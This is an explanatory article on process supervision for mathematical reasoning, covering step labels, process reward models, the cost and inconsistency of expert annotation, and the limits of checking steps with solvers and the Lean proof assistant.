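# Checking every reasoning step: why expert and formal verification limit process supervision, and what can replace human labels

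## Process supervision and what a step label says

Process supervision trains language models to reason by giving each step of a written solution its own label, usually "correct" or "incorrect". Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Both are mostly used to train a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's solutions. Both methods developed around mathematics problems, where outcome feedback takes almost no effort because a program can compare the final answer with the known correct one. Reliable step labels are harder to get, and *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as a central bottleneck. Researchers have obtained step labels from human experts, sampled continuations of a solution, language models acting as judges, and proof-checking software, but these labels do not all measure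 the same property of a step.

### Steps, and a worked example

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with nothing to mark where a step of reasoning ends. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned their model to start each step on a new line, and later work has mostly kept to line breaks. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered solutions from twelve models for *ProcessBench*, some models broke lines so often that a "step" was a fragment, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. The team therefore had another model re-divide the text before experts saw it. What counts as one step depends partly on formatting, and a label applies to everything the formatting puts in that step.

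To show their labelling screen, Lightman and colleagues used a school algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Here is a sound solution, next to a copy with a slip in step 4:

| Step | Sound solution | Flawed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x; the denominator is 3x − 7 | the same |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | the same |
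| 3 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | the same |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x − 7 |
| 5 | x = 14 | x = 7 |

The sound answer checks out, since 14/35 is 2/5. The flawed copy doubles the 3x but not the 7, and ends with 7/14, which is 1/2.

Outcome supervision labels the sound solution correct and the flawed copy incorrect. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from many such labels to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. The labels don't show that the error in the flawed copy began at step 4, so the model has to infer that from other examples. Lightman and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem and note that it gets worse on hard problems, where most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere and another "incorrect" label adds little information. Process supervision provides the error's location directly by labeling steps 1 to 3 correct and step 4 incorrect.

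Step 5 of the flawed copy is hard to label because "x = 7" follows from 5x = 6x − 7 but is false. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case and conclude that a step's correctness becomes ambiguous once an earlier step has gone wrong. The usual solution is the first-error convention, which labels all steps before the first mistake correct. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, marked the steps after the mistake incorrect as well, while Lightman's team left them out. Under either version, the label describes the solution so far. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes this explicit by attaching labels to prefixes (the problem plus the first few steps) instead of to single steps, so once a prefix contains an error, every longer one does too.

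Labelling steps only up to the first mistake discards some information, such as whether a second, independent mistake follows. Lightman's team accepted this partly to make the comparison between process and outcome supervision fairer. Under this convention, process and outcome labels carry the same information for a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the process labels add only the location of the first mistake.

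### What a process reward model computes

A process reward model (PRM) is usually a language model fine-tuned to output a number after each step. Given the problem P and the steps so far, s₁, …, sₜ, it returns a score rₜ between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the label of step t is "correct". It does not use later steps, so it can score a solution that is still being written.

Training compares the scores with the step labels. If yₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the standard cross-entropy loss over a solution is

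L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

and training adjusts the model to make L small. A score of 0.9 on a step with the label "correct" adds about 0.1 to the loss. The same score on a step with the label "incorrect" adds 2.3. The formula treats every label as true, so a confident and accurate PRM pays a heavy penalty wherever the label itself is wrong.

Suppose a trained PRM gives the five steps of the flawed copy scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.40. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to locate an error from such scores. The probability that the first mistake is at step 4 is the probability that steps 1 to 3 are all correct times the probability that step 4 is wrong, which is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.72.

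Comparing solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman's team multiplied the step scores to get the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. For the flawed copy the product is 0.07. If the steps of the sound solution score 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, its product is 0.84. Another common choice is to use the minimum step score, because a solution is considered only as good as its worst step. The minimum is 0.20 for the flawed copy and 0.95 for the sound solution. Multiplication lowers the scores of long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 for ten steps and 0.45 for forty, while the minimum stays at 0.98. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the choice made little difference (78.2% of problems solved with the product, 77.6% with the minimum).

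One of the two main uses of PRMs is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to the same problem and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The gain comes from sampling more solutions and choosing well among them, without changing the model. Deng and colleagues use a variant that keeps a solution up to its lowest-scoring step and has the model rewrite the rest.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model itself. The model samples solutions, and training makes high-reward text more likely. An ORM gives one reward at the end of a solution, while a PRM gives one after every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets each step's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, so the rewards for a solution add up to the logarithm of its product score. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral-7B,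 a 7-billion-parameter model, with step rewards from a PRM that had learned from automatic rather than human labels. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using ORM rewards. Uesato and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the PRM scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on the completed solutions.

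Best-of-N accuracy is only an indirect test of a PRM, because a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer and count as a success. ProcessBench tests error-finding directly. It contains 3,400 model-written solutions to problems from four datasets, ranging from GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Human experts marked the earliest error in each solution, if there was one. A verifier must identify that step or report that all steps are correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that a PRM scores below 0.5 as the PRM's answer.

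The headline figure, ProcessBench F1, combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies exactly the right step, and b the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. Then F1 = 2ab/(a + b), the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. A verifier that passes everything has b = 100% and a = 0, so its F1 is 0. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a PRM that passed 86.1% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 29.8% of the errors, which gave it an F1 of 44.3.

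### Why step labels were wanted

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision, using GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one faulty step. A school or a safety team can easily filter out wrong answers, so the researchers cared most about the errors that remain.

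The kind of supervision made little difference to final-answer accuracy. A model trained on final-answer correctness got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. With reward models used to pick among samples, these error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%. The quality of the reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct final answers, 12.4% had faulty reasoning when the model had learned from final answers alone (apart from five worked examples in its prompt), compared with 3.8% when a PRM was used both to train the model and to select among its samples.

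That contrast is weaker than it looks. The raters often disagreed, so the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must find the fault and 22.8% if one is enough, while the 3.8% ranges from 0.5% to 7.1%. An ORM also closed most of the gap, which weakens the case for human labels. When the researchers trained the same few-example model against an ORM's scores instead of the final answers, trace error fell to 5.5%. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained against an ORM reached 3.4%. The ORM's predictions agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. The researchers were surprised by this and warned that it might be specific to the dataset.

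A right final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. In easy arithmetic, a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, so a right answer is good evidence that the steps are right. Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in only 3.5% of the right-answer GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. The share was 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 32.2% on OlympiadBench. On Omni-MATH it was 51.8%, so a right answer there is almost no guide to whether the steps are right.

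Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the same comparison on MATH, with reward models built on GPT-4 and far more human labels. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used the PRM to choose one, which had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On recent school and competition exams that the models could not have seen in pre-training, with 100 samples per problem, choosing with the PRM gave the right answer to 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

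The two reward models were trained on different data, however. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's consisted mostly of wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the data, the team used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. The models trained with step labels were better at choosing solutions at every data size. Outcome labels also worked better when they came from the large PRM than when they came from checking final answers, because the PRM could reject a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

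Lightman's team saw no real conflict with the DeepMind result. In their data, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and the advantage of step labels appeared with scale. This explanation seems plausible, although the harder problems probably contributed too. The score of 78.2% is now dated. By early 2025, Zhang and colleagues measured 87.1% on MATH from a model with 7 billion parameters, using a majority vote over eight samples and no reward model.

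### Four meanings of "correct"

A step labeled "correct" may have any of four different properties, depending on who or what issued the label.

The most natural reading of a step label is validity, meaning that the step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Human experts supply these labels, but they are rarely told to judge validity alone. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to flag a step that was incorrect, or one that would have to be undone before reaching the right solution. Lightman's labellers could choose "neutral" for a step that was technically valid but a poor suggestion. Both schemes mix usefulness with validity. Still, step 4 of the flawed copy fails on any reading, whatever happens afterwards.

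Under the reachability definition, a step counts as correct if the right answer can still be reached from it. To test this, a model samples completions, which continue from that step to a final answer. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and the steps so far. That probability depends on which model writes the completions. A model that continues faithfully from the false equation 5x = 6x − 7 gets 7, so step 4 is labeled incorrect, but a model that notices the error and goes back gets the right answer, 14, so the same step is labeled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) objects that correctness is intrinsic to a step and should not vary with the model.

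Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name PRM for models that score the current step, and call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. Common usage ignores this distinction, which can cause problems when step scores are combined. If a model solves a problem half the time, several correct opening steps may each score about 0.5 for eventual success, and multiplying those scores halves the total at every step even though nothing has gone wrong. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, found that multiplying scores for eventual success consistently performed badly, whereas multiplying scores from a PRM trained on human step labels performed comparably to taking the minimum step score.

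A step label can also record a third property, approval by a model judge. Researchers prompt or train a language model to judge whether a step is sound, and its verdict becomes the label. Gadetsky and colleagues replace the written verdict with the probability that the model assigns to a plus or a minus sign after each step. The judge is normally asked whether the step is valid, so its approval is best treated as an estimate of validity that includes the judge's errors. For example, a judge that overlooks the undoubled 7 approves step 4.

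Labels for the remaining property, provability, come from a solver, which decides whether logical formulas can all be true together, or a proof assistant, which checks formal proofs mechanically. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, label a logical step by having a solver look for a case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the step is correct. In the fraction example, the solver would look for an x with 5x = 2(3x − 7) but 5x ≠ 6x − 14. None exists, so the sound step 4 passes. For the flawed version, it would look for an x with 5x = 2(3x − 7) but 5x ≠ 6x − 7. It would find x = 14, so that step fails.

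Kamoi's team checks each step independently, so step 5 of the flawed copy would pass because x = 7 follows from 5x = 6x − 7. Under the first-error convention, the same step is either labeled incorrect or left unlabeled. A formal verdict also applies to the formula, not to the sentence a model wrote. If a translator corrects the flawed line to 5x = 6x − 14, the solver will certify an equation that isn't in the solution.

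## What it costs to have experts check every step

A human expert can judge a reasoning step as the model wrote it, without first translating it into a formula. That makes expert labels the natural standard for judging cheaper labels, but they take a lot of skilled time. The time depends on the length of the solution, the difficulty of the problem and how many people have to read it before anyone trusts the result.

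### What an annotator does with one solution

PRM800K is the largest public set of human step labels. Lightman and colleagues collected it to compare process and outcome supervision. A labeller saw a competition problem, its correct final answer and a model-written solution divided into steps, and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. On the flawed copy of the fraction problem, the labeller would mark step 4 negative and stop there. Checking that 2 times 7 is 14 takes seconds, but checking a step that applies a theorem or rearranges a long expression takes much longer, because the labeller has to redo the work to be sure.

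The team gave the labellers the final answer, which sometimes helped them clear up their own misunderstandings. It did not give them a reference solution (a worked solution known to be right), to avoid biasing them towards one way of solving the problem.

In the team's first, slower design, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all of them were bad. The alternatives were often repetitive, and some solutions ran through many reasonable steps without making progress. This phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset. In the second phase, labellers received complete solutions and stopped at the first step they rated negative.

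Before joining the second phase, each labeller had to mark 30 test solutions and match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then slipped 10 to 20 more test problems into each of ten rounds of collection, and removed labellers whose work got worse. They collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding the test items and the tasks that labellers could not complete removed roughly a quarter of the labels, which left about 800,000 for training, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

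Uesato and colleagues needed similar precautions for grade-school arithmetic. Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, from which the researchers derived a label for every step. To qualify, candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had already agreed. Only 21 of 91 candidates joined the pool. The researchers assigned a fifth of the training problems to two annotators each, and threw out all the work of four annotators who agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time. Discarding this work and the ambiguous problems removed about 20% of the data, leaving 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

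At first, the same team also asked annotators to write a corrected version of the faulty step, but dropped this because the task was hard to specify. For example, some annotators corrected a step towards the reference solution even when the model had been following a different, equally valid route.

### Harder problems need scarcer readers, and more of them

For ProcessBench, the error-finding test described above, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and required them to pass an exam. Many of the problems were still difficult for them. Although the annotators did not have to solve the problems themselves, they reported hesitating when they were unsure how to solve one, which made them slower and less accurate. The team therefore gave them reference solutions. This makes sense for a benchmark built on old olympiad problems, but it works only when somebody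 has already solved the problem.

Three experts read each solution. If they did not all pick the same first error (or all find none), a fourth and then a fifth expert read it, until three of them agreed. When five readings did not produce three matching verdicts, the team discarded the solution, and about 30% of solutions ended that way. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed this often:

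| Source of problems | Flawed solutions | Fully correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (hardest olympiad set) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

True agreement was lower because these figures exclude every solution the experts never agreed on. If each discarded solution took five readings, ProcessBench needed five to six expert readings for every solution it kept.

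The experts also could not save time by accepting solutions with right answers unchecked, since about half of those in the Omni-MATH portion contained a faulty step. The rate of such faults rose with problem difficulty for every model that had written solutions, so the pattern was not due to a single model.

Solutions to harder problems are also longer. In ProcessBench, flawed GSM8K solutions average 5.3 steps, and 3.4% have ten or more. Flawed OlympiadBench solutions average 8.9 steps, and 33.9% have ten or more.

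*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives pay figures for a set of 3,595 science and logic solutions with the first error marked. The annotators had bachelor's degrees, and those who checked science questions had degrees in the matching subject. Checking one solution took about 10 minutes in a pilot, so the team paid $2 per solution, or $12 an hour, which is above the minimum wage in their country. Solutions averaged 13.7 steps, so one reader took about 44 seconds and earned about 15 cents per step. Three people read each solution and the team discarded about 15% of the solutions, so each usable one took about 35 minutes of reading and cost about $7. These figures exclude the time spent on quality inspection and settling disagreements.

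Olympiad proofs by leading models take far longer to check. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which required a proof or another open-ended answer. Its 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Even so, the average solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. Grading and reviewing all 200 solutions took over 500 hours and produced 1,860 labelled steps.

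Much of that time seems to go into judging each step, since judging olympiad proofs only as a whole was quicker. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four undergraduates decide whether each of 864 model-written proofs was correct. Two judged each proof, and a third settled disagreements. The work took about 90 hours, or 6 minutes a proof.

| Labelling effort | Annotators | Verdict | Human time per solution |
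|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Undergraduates, two or three per proof | Whole proof correct or not | about 6 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues | Bachelor's graduates, three per solution | First wrong step, with type and cause of error | about 30 minutes, before discussion |
| Pandit and colleagues | Mostly graduate-level, one grading and three rounds of review | Every step correct or not | about 153 minutes |

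The three rows differ in subject, annotators and strictness as well as in the kind of verdict, so step labels alone don't explain the 25-fold gap between the first and the last. Differences in thoroughness may also account for some of it, since six minutes is enough to read an olympiad proof two or three times but leaves little time to verify each inference.

Writing trustworthy reasoning is also slow, even when experts start from a draft. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of university-level questions, 17 people with at least a master's degree spent 945 hours screening and revising questions and checking the reasoning attached to each. They kept 449 questions, an average of about two hours of work per question kept.

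### The arithmetic at training scale

Checking Hard2Verify's 1,860 steps took 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. At that rate, producing 800,000 labels, the size of PRM800K, would take roughly 215,000 hours, which is more than a century for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what PRM800K cost. PRM800K's steps came from easier problems, most of its solutions did not go through three rounds of review, and its labellers worked much faster. LSR-Ben's rate of 44 seconds a step gives a better idea of the low end. With a single reader, 800,000 labels would take just under 10,000 hours and cost about $117,000 in wages. A large company can afford that for a single dataset, but it would struggle to hire enough people for the olympiad version at any price, because few people can do the work.

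Labelling one dataset is also not enough, because reinforcement learning requires scoring whatever the model writes during training, which is far more than any labelled dataset contains. Uesato and colleagues scored 96 candidates for each step of each solution. With about six steps per solution and 7,118 training problems, one pass requires around four million scores, about 400 times the number of human labels they had. A PRM can score the steps instead of annotators, but its accuracy is limited by the labels it was trained on.

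Evaluation alone can produce more solutions than people can read. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 university-level exercises, most of them proofs, and sampled 16 solutions to each, or 4,800 per model. Reading one model's solutions once would take a person 800 hours, even at LSR-Ben's ten minutes each. The team had a language model grade the solutions and had people check 600 in total across all the models.

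Labels also lose some of their value as models improve. Lightman's team took every labelled solution from one model to get the most out of a limited budget. A stronger model attempts harder problems and makes different, less obvious mistakes, which someone then has to label at the higher rate. PRMs that do well on ProcessBench do much worse on the newer solutions in Hard2Verify.

### Why experts disagree about the same step

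Experts are rather inconsistent at locating the mistake in a wrong solution and at catching bad reasoning behind a right answer.

To check their grader, Fang and colleagues had two annotators, each with a doctorate in mathematics or comparable training, independently judge 180 of the solutions. The annotators agreed on whether to accept or reject in 89.4% of cases. When both rejected a solution, they named the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time. The sample is small (the 95% interval for exact agreement runs from 43% to 62%), but the result fits ProcessBench, where experts agreed much less on flawed solutions than on correct ones. Agreement is harder on flawed solutions because experts must also pick the same step out of eight or nine.

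On right-answer solutions, Uesato and colleagues' raters gave the same overall verdict 87% of the time. That sounds high until one allows for luck. Most of these solutions were sound, so two raters who usually said "correct" would often match by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The team reported a kappa of 0.34, which implies a chance agreement of about 80%. The raters therefore achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance. On the training data, which came from problems the model mostly got wrong, agreement about the first mistake was 92% with a kappa of 0.915. The researchers had already removed the least consistent annotators on the basis of the same solutions, so that figure is a little flattering. Their explanation for the gap is that a wrong answer usually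 goes back to one clear-cut slip, while a fault that leaves the answer intact can be subtle.

Some disagreement comes from differences in skill. Most candidates failed to qualify for Uesato's annotator pool, even though the problems were for schoolchildren. But two excellent mathematicians can also label the same step differently because they apply different standards, and the written rules of these projects show how many decisions annotators have to make.

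Skipped justifications are the most common difficulty in proofs. Suppose a model proves one case and then writes that the second "follows by a similar argument". Pandit and colleagues told annotators to check whether the argument also works for the second case, and to accept the step only if it does. When a proof omits a case, no written line contains the error, so their rule was to label the concluding step "incorrect". Without such a rule, an annotator could just as reasonably label the earlier step that set out the cases "incorrect". ProcessBench counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the validity of the solution, and otherwise encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise, so a specialist may accept a gap in the reasoning that a more cautious reader rejects.

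Annotators also need a convention for labeling the steps after an error. Hard2Verify marks a step incorrect if it depends on an earlier mistake, even when the step's own logic is sound. Step 5 of the flawed fraction solution (x = 7) would fail for that reason. A later step that didn't use the bad equation could still pass under Hard2Verify, but not under Uesato's scheme.

PRM800K's neutral label was meant to absorb ambiguous cases, but its definition was unsettled. The main text of Lightman's paper counts steps as neutral if they are subtly misleading, or valid but poor suggestions. The summary of the labelling instructions calls a step neutral if it is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress. Under the second definition, a correct step counts as negative if its calculation is hard to check. For example, a strict labeller could mark a jump from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 straight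 to x = 14 as negative, even though it is correct. The team put off part of the problem by leaving open whether to count neutral steps as good or bad when scoring solutions.

Trivial formatting can also affect annotators' judgments. One of Uesato's annotators marked a sound solution as faulty because it had an empty step before the final answer, but the researchers disagreed with that label.

Clearer rules can resolve cases like these, though more expertise would not. Before the main annotation began, Pandit's team labelled three solutions themselves, compared their judgments with the annotators' over several rounds, and rewrote the instructions. Sun and colleagues showed each annotator the others' conflicting verdicts and reasons, which the annotator could accept or rebut in writing, for up to two rounds. Agreement among all three annotators then ranged from 72.0% of solutions in mixed logical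 reasoning to 92.1% in inductive reasoning. These rates are not comparable with ProcessBench's because some annotators had changed their minds after reading a colleague's argument.

Discarding the solutions on which experts cannot agree makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it wastes the hours spent checking them and is likely to leave too few of the cases where a verifier would be most useful. In ProcessBench, the harder problems needed more annotators to reach agreement, so the discarded solutions were probably harder than average.

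### Getting more out of each hour

The simplest way to reduce annotators' work is to have them stop at the first error. If a nine-step solution goes wrong at step 4, the annotator reads only four steps and doesn't have to decide how to label the rest. Errors in ProcessBench tend to come early, so this saves a substantial amount of work. Annotators still have to read correct solutions to the end, so the savings will shrink as models make fewer mistakes.

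Choosing more carefully which solutions to label can save more. Lightman and colleagues looked for convincing wrong solutions, ones that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in the wrong answer. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so human labels are sure to correct it. Labels on an obviously bad solution would mostly match the scores the PRM already gives. In each of the ten rounds, the team sampled many solutions per problem, showed labellers the most convincing wrong ones and retrained the PRM on the results. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase were correct, but 74.1% of the step labels were positive because errors usually follow several good steps.

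The team estimated that when they mostly chose convincing wrong solutions for labelling, each label was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The estimate came from a test in which their large process reward model (PRM) replaced human labellers. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the team built a training set from the high scorers. 80% of the set were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the remainder. The large PRM labelled them, and the team compared the resulting reward models with others trained on random selections of various sizes.

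The factor of 2.6 is a saving in labels. The saving in human hours could be smaller, because the method deliberately picks solutions with subtle mistakes, which take a person longer to check than glaring ones. The model that did the labelling in the simulation takes the same time over both. In the simulation, retraining the selecting model between rounds, as the team had done with human labels, made the process unstable and the final reward models no better. Even if the full saving carried over to olympiad proofs, the 215,000 hours would only fall to about 83,000. It would not carry over directly, because the method needs a known final answer to tell which convincing solutions are wrong, and a proof has none.

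Uesato's team used a cruder version of the same idea. They chose problems where the model's most common answer was wrong and labelled three solutions to each, so their small labelling budget went to difficult problems.

A more radical option is to have people check a sample and trust the rest. Yang and colleagues wanted verdicts on about 20,000 proofs. They estimated that checking them all by hand would take at least 1,200 hours, though the rate they had measured implies closer to 2,100. Instead, they had three language models give a total of five verdicts on each proof and kept only the proofs on which all five matched. They then grouped these proofs into batches by problem source, prompting method and the model that wrote them. People checked a few dozen proofs from each batch in up to three rounds. To pass, the human and model verdicts had to agree on at least 75% of proofs in the first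 round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. Yang and colleagues dropped any batch that failed a round. Of the 30 batches, 18 passed, with average agreement of 94.3%, and the human work took less than 100 hours.

The saving of more than twelvefold comes from using human verdicts to estimate the average agreement rate of a batch instead of to judge each proof. Nobody has read most of the proofs in an accepted batch. The estimate is also imprecise with only about 30 proofs checked, so a batch that only just passed could, by the team's calculation, have a true agreement rate as low as 79%. Requiring all five verdicts to match also removes the proofs on which the models disagree, which are likely to include many of those that most need an expert.

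## Why a proof checker cannot simply take the experts' place

A proof checker gives the same verdict on a step every time, usually within seconds, whereas two experts can disagree. But it works only on formal statements, and models write most of their reasoning in ordinary prose. A person or a program has to translate each step first, and the checker cannot detect a bad translation.

### What the software guarantees

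A solver such as Z3 tests a step by searching for a counterexample, as in the fraction problem above. It needs no help but is reliable only on restricted kinds of formulas. On harder ones, such as whole-number equations that multiply unknowns together, it may return "unknown" or never finish.

A proof assistant such as Lean can express far more mathematics, but somebody has to supply the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does this checking. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, so they can cite standard results instead of proving them again.

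For step 4 of the sound fraction solution, the process has three stages. The first is translation, or autoformalization if a program does it. A reasonable translation into Lean is:

```
theorem step4 (x : ℝ) (h : 5 * x = 2 * (3 * x - 7)) :
    5 * x = 6 * x - 14 := by linarith
```

The first bracket declares x to be a real number, the second gives the premise, and the conclusion comes after the colon. The second stage is to search for a proof, and here the command `linarith`, which handles linear arithmetic, is enough. Finally, the kernel checks the proof that `linarith` builds. For step 4 of the flawed copy, every search would fail, because the conclusion does not follow from the premise.

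The last stage is very reliable, though not perfect. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness (its guarantee against proving false statements), as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Running several independently written checkers on the same proof makes it unlikely that such a bug will let a false statement through. The first stage has no comparable safeguard, because the kernel never receives the original sentence.

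### How translations go wrong

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed code. But it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Ordinary prose leaves out many such details. "Call the numerator x" does not specify what kind of number x is. If a translator chooses natural numbers, step 5 of the sound solution becomes false and cannot be proved, although the original step is correct. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 × 0 − 14 equals 0, and both x = 0 and x = 14 satisfy 5x = 6x − 14. The equation therefore no longer implies x = 14.

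Lean's conventions can also let a wrong step through. Lean defines x/0 as 0 so that every division has a value. Suppose a model solves x²/x = 0 and answers x = 0. The answer is wrong because the left side is undefined at 0, but in Lean 0²/0 equals 0, so Lean accepts a proof that x = 0 is a solution.

Other errors come from misreading the problem. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows one in a question about the minimum cost of buying at least 550 doughnuts at $7.49 a dozen. The right answer is $344.54 for 46 dozen. One specialised translation model applied the price to each doughnut, which would make the minimum $4,134.48. Its statement also contained a type error that stopped it from compiling, but fixing that error alone would have produced valid code in which the correct answer was false.

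A translation can also be weaker than the original theorem. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI released in October 2026 with accompanying Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. A reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily think the checker had verified the proof of the conjecture itself.

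Vacuous translations, whose premises contradict one another, are worse because anything follows from a contradiction. They arise easily when a translator lists all the earlier lines of a solution as premises. For step 5 of the flawed copy, those premises would include 5x = 2(3x − 7), which makes x equal to 14, and 5x = 6x − 7, which makes it 7. Lean could then prove that x = 7, or that x = 1,000. Once a solution translated this way contains one false equation, every later step can pass.

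Some steps are hard to translate because Lean's library, Mathlib, lacks the concepts they use. Of the 321 university-level problems that Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected in *MathAdv*, 23 have no Lean version because of gaps in Mathlib. At the research level, even stating a problem can take a lot of code. According to Buzzard, one Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

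Even a faithful translation may take a lot of work to prove. A mathematician can accept "the other case follows by symmetry" after a moment's thought, but *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a step can require a long formal proof. A prover has to write out the argument for the other case, while the annotators of Hard2Verify only had to satisfy themselves that it carried over.

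### What a failed proof means

A successful proof shows that the formal statement is true. But a failed search does not show that the step is false, because the translation may be wrong or the prover may have stopped searching too early.

Patel's team ran into this problem with a tutoring system that translates a student's proof into Lean one step at a time. If the Lean code for a step produces any error other than an unfinished proof, the system marks the student's step as wrong, though the team acknowledges that the translation may be at fault. On elementary proofs about natural numbers, GPT-4o-mini translated 32.9% of steps correctly, or 56.8% when it also had a reference proof. The model is small and now old, but a tutor with this error rate would often mark students' steps as wrong because of its own translation errors.

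*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a checker that tolerates the ambiguity. For each step of a solution, GPT-4o either marks it as needing no check, as with a summary of earlier work, or writes a Lean theorem that would justify it. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, then tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved.

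The team tested each stage on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 problems from the MATH training set. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (71%) became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 25,017 of those (81%). GPT-4o-mini judged that 80.9% of the statements matched the original step's meaning well and that 18.6% matched it poorly. These figures imply that between 44% and 57% of all steps had both a proof and a good translation, depending on how much the two overlap. Some of the other steps needed no check.

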